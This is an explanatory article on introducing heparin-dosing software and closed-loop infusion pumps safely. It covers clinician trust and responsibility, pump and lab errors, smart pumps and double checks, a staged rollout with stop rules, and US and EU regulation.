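Some clinicians are cautious because they are unsure the software works. A senior cardiologist quoted in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* said of AI, "It needs to prove that it works safely in our patients." *Physicians' Perspectives on AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Vijayakumar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports similar demands for trial evidence from 12 interviews about CURATE.AI, a program that calculates doses from a patient's own earlier responses. External validation, a silent trial and then a randomized trial would answer this concern for heparin.

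Clinicians may not change what they do even when evidence removes the justification for caution. Most of the New England residents kept choosing their own doses despite the evidence for the nomogram.

Some clinicians are also concerned about who is responsible for an error. In an interview with Vijayakumar and colleagues, one doctor said that software counts as decision support only if "the doctor needs to make the final decision." This requirement protects the doctor's authority, but it also makes the doctor responsible for a dose that someone else's model calculated.

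A trial cannot settle that question. Suppose one shows that a heparin program lowers major bleeding from 10% to 8%. About 80 of every 1,000 patients treated with it will still bleed, and some of them might not have bled on the dose their doctor would have chosen. The doctor who accepted the program's dose will have to explain the bleeding to the family, and "it is better on average" may not feel like an adequate answer.

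Hospitals that use a nomogram have largely settled in advance who is responsible for the dose. At Vanderbilt, for example, the nurse-managed protocol sets the aPTT target (60 to 110 seconds for a pulmonary embolism, according to VUMC News), and a nurse who follows the table correctly is not expected to justify the size of each dose change. Legal duties aside, a hospital could treat a dosing program the same way by approving it for named groups of patients, limiting the doses it may recommend and taking responsibility for advice within those limits. Without such an arrangement, a doctor who rejects a well-tested program may be protecting themselves more than the patient.

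## From a recommended dose to a safe infusion

After a clinician accepts a recommended dose, someone has to set a pump to deliver it, and the pump has to keep running. *Attributes of errors, facilitators, and barriers related to rate control* (Park, You and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which a wrong rate accounted for 536 of 925 intravenous drug errors (58%). A better dosing algorithm would prevent few of these errors, and some of the same mistakes can corrupt the data the algorithm uses.

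### Where a correct dose goes wrong

Suppose an 80-kilogram patient should receive a bolus of 6,400 units and then 1,440 units an hour, but someone enters the patient's weight in pounds, 176, in a field meant for kilograms. The program now recommends 14,080 units and then 3,168 units an hour, 2.2 times the intended amounts. A pump limit in units per kilogram won't catch this if the pump uses the same wrong weight, because the rate still works out to an ordinary 18 units per kilogram per hour. A limit on total units per hour could catch it.

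Errors in handling blood results can also lead to a wrong dose. If a nurse puts the wrong patient's label on a tube, one person's aPTT will guide another person's infusion. Late results cause a subtler error. For example, a nurse might draw blood at 6:00, a doctor might raise the rate at 8:00, and the laboratory might report a low aPTT at 9:00. A program that uses the time of the report instead of the time of the blood draw will treat the result as a response to the new rate and raise the rate again.

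The pump rate then depends on the concentration of heparin in the bag. Suppose a hospital stocks heparin at both 100 and 50 units per milliliter. To give 1,440 units an hour, the pump must deliver 14.4 milliliters an hour from the stronger bag or 28.8 from the weaker one. If a nurse sets the pump for the weaker bag but hangs the stronger one, the patient gets twice the intended dose while the pump's screen shows the correct dose.

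A mix-up of concentrations caused one of the best-known heparin overdoses. In November 2007, the Los Angeles Times reported that staff at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center had flushed the intravenous lines of the actor Dennis Quaid's newborn twins with heparin at 10,000 units per milliliter instead of 10. The twins survived. The error did not come from a dosing calculation, and a pump limit would not have prevented it because staff give flushes by hand.

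Some typing errors are easier to catch than others. A nurse who enters 144 milliliters an hour instead of 14.4 sets a rate of 14,400 units an hour, which any sensible limit would block. Entering 17.4 gives 1,740 units an hour, which is 21% too much but well within the range some patients need.

The pump can also stop without the program detecting it. *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* (Lyons, Furniss and colleagues, 2018) describes a pump with a flat battery and another that staff had paused to give an antibiotic. Some nurses stopped infusions when patients left the ward for tests, so that no nurse had to go with them. With heparin, such a pause can make the next blood result misleadingly low, as described earlier.

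### What the safeguards catch

In a study by Lyons and colleagues, trained observers compared 2,008 running infusions of all kinds with the orders and local policies at 16 English hospital trusts. They found errors in 11.5% of infusions, and in 7.0% of those in critical care. Only 1.1% of infusions had an error that could have harmed the patient, and the observers judged none likely to cause lasting harm.

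This is fairly reassuring about delivery, but the observers did not judge whether the ordered dose suited the patient. If a program recommended far too much heparin and a nurse delivered exactly that dose, the observers would have counted the infusion as correct.

#### Pump limits

A "smart" pump contains a drug library, a list of drugs with dose limits. A nurse can override a soft limit after a warning but cannot exceed a hard limit. In the English study, the error rate was 10.3% with smart pumps and 10.8% with other pumps, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The library had no suitable entry for a third of the smart-pump infusions, and staff used it for 84% of the rest. The study would also have missed any error that a pump had already blocked, so it is better evidence about common mistakes than about rare, very large overdoses.

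Pump logs record blocked attempts to exceed a hard limit. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) covers 35,738 infusions given in 2023 in five units in Bogotá. The pumps blocked 5,589 such attempts. One would have given noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, at 350 times the maximum rate. But staff used the drug library for only 66% of infusions, and the others had no drug-specific limits.

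The paper also claims that the system prevented 76% of potential adverse events, but its data do not support this. The figure matches the proportion of blocks in one set that involved just three drugs (1,381 of 1,814). The researchers did not measure harm or report separate results for heparin.

Many blocked attempts would probably not have harmed the patient, since a nurse may notice the mistake at once or trigger several blocks while correcting it. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* (Herrero, Cano and colleagues, 2025) cites a much lower estimate of the benefit, in which smart pumps prevented errors in almost one per 1,000 admissions, based on about 1.5 million infusions in England.

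#### Double checks

In an independent double check, a second nurse works out the dose without seeing the first nurse's answer. If each nurse misses one error in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss one in 100. Most of the benefit disappears if the second nurse just confirms the number on the screen. With dosing software, two nurses who only compare the pump with the recommendation won't notice if the recommendation is wrong. To check that, one of them has to work out the dose again from the blood result.

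There is little direct evidence on how much the second nurse's check improves safety. *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors* (Waterson, Al-Jaber and colleagues, 2020) examined pump logs from a hospital in Riyadh that required two nurses to check high-risk drugs. Over about 1.05 million infusions programmed from the pumps' drug library, staff canceled and corrected 10,017 wrong drug selections and 8,533 wrong doses, typically within half a minute. The logs do not record which corrections came from a second nurse or how many errors both nurses missed. The lead author works for the company that makes the pumps.

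The Riyadh library had separate entries for low-dose and high-dose heparin, each with its own hourly maximum. Separate entries allow a tighter limit for patients who need less, but a nurse who picks the wrong entry also gets the wrong limit.

#### Links between pumps and records

Waterson and colleagues cite an estimate that dose limits alone can prevent only 28% of intravenous drug errors, because they don't check whether the pump is connected to the right patient. Barcodes help nurses correct wrong-patient errors. In a simulation the paper cites, nurses corrected 88% of these errors with a barcode pump, compared with 58% with an ordinary smart pump and 46% with a traditional one.

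With a two-way link, the electronic record sends the ordered rate to the pump, a nurse confirms it, and the pump reports what it delivers. Waterson and colleagues also cite a roughly threefold fall in programming problems after hospitals adopted such links, though that figure relies on staff reporting their own errors. In an earlier project summarized by Park and colleagues, an intensive care unit connected its pumps to the record to detect programming errors. The system produced 970 alerts on 25,040 infusions (3.9%), and a pharmacist followed up each alert. An alert does not necessarily mean there was an error, but one alert per 26 infusions is few enough for staff to check.

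For heparin, the data the pump sends to the dosing program may be more valuable than the data it receives, because they include pauses and rate changes.

### Errors removed and errors spread

Software that calculates the dose and sends it to the pump would prevent arithmetic slips, misread table rows and most typing errors. It could also act on a result as soon as it arrives and remind staff when the next sample is due. But it would not prevent a wrong weight, a mislabeled tube or a contaminated sample, and it might act on these errors faster than a person would.

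It would also lose some protection that staff now provide. Lyons and colleagues found several inaccurate prescriptions that nurses had corrected on their own. Such corrections are not always safe. In one case, a doctor ordered a slow infusion of an antibiotic because the patient's kidneys were failing, but nurses assumed the order was a mistake and gave the drug over a few minutes.

The new danger is a fault that affects every patient at once while each recommendation looks reasonable on its own. For example, a laboratory might switch to a less sensitive aPTT reagent without anyone updating the program's target range, or a software update might introduce a mix-up between seconds and ratios.

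In a hypothetical hospital, 40 patients are on heparin and each is tested four times a day, so staff make 160 dosing decisions daily. If they get 1% wrong, they make 584 errors a year. A program that gets 0.1% wrong would make about 58. But if one fault made all 160 daily recommendations wrong, it would take a little over three days to cancel the year's reduction in errors.

Hospitals therefore need to monitor the program as well as each patient. If it normally raises about a third of doses and suddenly raises two-thirds, someone should investigate the same day. Staff should also retest it after any change to the reagent, anti-Xa kit, standard bag or software, and keep a paper nomogram ready in case they have to switch the program off.

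### A staged introduction

A hospital can limit these risks by giving the software more control only as evidence accumulates. The stages and thresholds below are a proposal based on the evidence so far, not an established standard.

Before staff see any of the program's doses, the hospital should run a silent trial to measure how often inputs are missing, late or wrong, and have independent clinicians review the recommendations. If the reviewers find no dangerous dose among 3,000, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, and higher if many of the doses came from the same few patients. If the program recommends continuing full-dose heparin during a major bleed, the hospital should halt the trial until developers have found and fixed the cause.

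The **advice with approval** stage, which is ordinary decision support, needs a randomized comparison with the hospital's nomogram. As estimated earlier, a trial large enough to show better time in range could be far too small to show fewer major bleeds. An independent committee should therefore keep counting bleeds and clots long after the blood results look good, and stop the program if either becomes clearly more common.

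**Small changes within fixed limits.** The program makes small rate changes by itself, but only in stable patients. This requires evidence from the previous stage that clinicians almost always accepted changes of this size, and that the ones they rejected would have done little harm. The total change needs a limit as well as each step. If the program can raise the rate by 10% every six hours, four increases would take it from 1,440 units an hour to 2,108. A second limit could keep the rate within 15% of the last one a person approved.

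In **closed-loop dosing**, the program controls the infusion over a wider range. This would need its own randomized trial, after simulations that include failed sensors, delayed results and sudden bleeding. Its benefit over the previous stage is doubtful with current blood tests. A heparin program that receives four results a day would save a nurse only four approvals, whereas an insulin system that adjusts the dose every 12 minutes makes 120 decisions a day, too many for a nurse to approve. Closed-loop heparin makes sense mainly if someone develops a reliable test that can run automatically every few minutes.

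From the second stage on, certain events should stop the program from changing an individual patient's dose. The platelet and hemoglobin thresholds here are the ones at which Ventura's nurses call a doctor, with the hemoglobin units corrected.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Blood result over an hour late | Keep the current rate, make no further changes and alert the nurse |
| aPTT jumps more than the dose change can explain | Repeat the test from another site, and pause heparin if the result is dangerously high |
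| Platelets fall by 30% or below 100,000 | Doctor checks for heparin-induced thrombocytopenia before any increase |
| Hemoglobin falls by more than 2 grams per deciliter | Doctor looks for bleeding |
| Major bleeding | Stop heparin at once and call a doctor |
| Pump and record show different rates | Nurse checks the pump, bag and line |

These responses differ because no single heparin setting is safe in every emergency. Stopping the pump protects a bleeding patient but soon leaves a patient with a new pulmonary embolism unprotected. Continuing at the last rate keeps treating the embolism but can worsen bleeding.

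### Rules in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. US law exempts decision support software that meets all four criteria explained in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). This guidance, reissued on January 29, is not binding and has no heparin example, so applying it to software that recommends heparin doses requires inference.

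- **The software must not analyze images, signals or patterns.** One aPTT result is probably acceptable. But FDA treats a series of troponin tests (a marker of heart damage) over 24 hours as a pattern, so a program that analyzes a day's aPTT results might fail.
- **It must work from recognized medical information.** Weight, laboratory results and published guidelines should qualify.
- **It must support a clinician's decision, not give a specific directive.** A list of options passes, while a single rate such as 1,600 units an hour probably does not. The agency does not intend to enforce its rules when only one option is clinically appropriate, but this is hard to argue for heparin, since hospitals' tables give different doses for the same result.
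- **The clinician must be able to review the basis for the advice independently.** This rules out urgent decisions that leave no time for review. It also requires a plain description of the method, its data and its validation.

At FDA's public briefing *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (March 2026), an official explained that software does not become a device just because it is used in acute care. A nurse usually has time to check a routine dose change after an aPTT of 50 seconds, but has less time after an aPTT of 150 seconds.

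Machine-learning software that recommends a single infusion rate is therefore probably a regulated device. Software that shows the relevant row of the hospital's own nomogram, along with the inputs and alternatives, is more likely to qualify for an exemption.

A closed-loop pump is a medical device. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends that manufacturers study how patients' responses vary, what happens when components fail or data arrive late, and whether staff become less attentive once control is automated. It also defines a "fallback mode", the state a device enters when it detects a fault. Manufacturers should identify where the device relies on less information than clinicians do, and a pump guided only by the aPTT is one example. Developers who use machine learning should discuss their design and testing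 with FDA, as the guidance makes no specific recommendations on it.

Hospitals must also meet the standards of their accrediting body. For those accredited by the Joint Commission, the *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, include three requirements for anticoagulants. Hospitals must have approved protocols for reversing each drug and managing bleeding, have protocols for patients on oral anticoagulants around the time of surgery, and use premixed bags or prefilled syringes when these are available. The first and third apply to heparin whether a nurse, an adviser or a closed-loop pump sets the rate, but none of the three covers how to calculate the dose.

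An older version, the Joint Commission's *National Patient Safety Goal for anticoagulant therapy* (2018), went further, requiring dosing protocols, a policy on blood tests and programmable pumps for continuous heparin. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues new requirements to curb harm from blood thinners* reported that the goal covered hospitals, but the version updated in November 2025 lists only nursing care centers and outpatient medical centers. Hospitals still have to follow separate rules on giving drugs safely, so they should not take the change as permission to drop these precautions.

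Several of the 2026 goals address the failures described above, though they are not specific to anticoagulants. Staff must identify patients in two ways and label blood tubes in front of the patient. Hospitals must report critical results on time and limit the number of drug concentrations they stock. A heparin program would depend on all four practices.

### Rules in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) places software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient, and to III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A heparin overdose can cause a fatal brain bleed, so a regulator could reasonably put software that recommends heparin doses in class III, even if a clinician approves each dose. The regulation lists closed-loop systems as an example of class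 III treatment devices, so an automatic heparin pump would almost certainly be in class III. An outside body must assess devices in all of these classes before they go on sale.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including risk management, checks on training data, automatic logging and human oversight. A medical device counts as high-risk if it relies on AI for its function or safety and needs an outside assessment under the device regulation. This definition would cover a machine-learning heparin adviser and a closed-loop pump that used a learned model. A calculator that only applies a fixed table probably falls outside the Act.

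These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. Until then, a developer can sell either system without meeting the AI Act's high-risk duties, but must still comply with the Medical Device Regulation.
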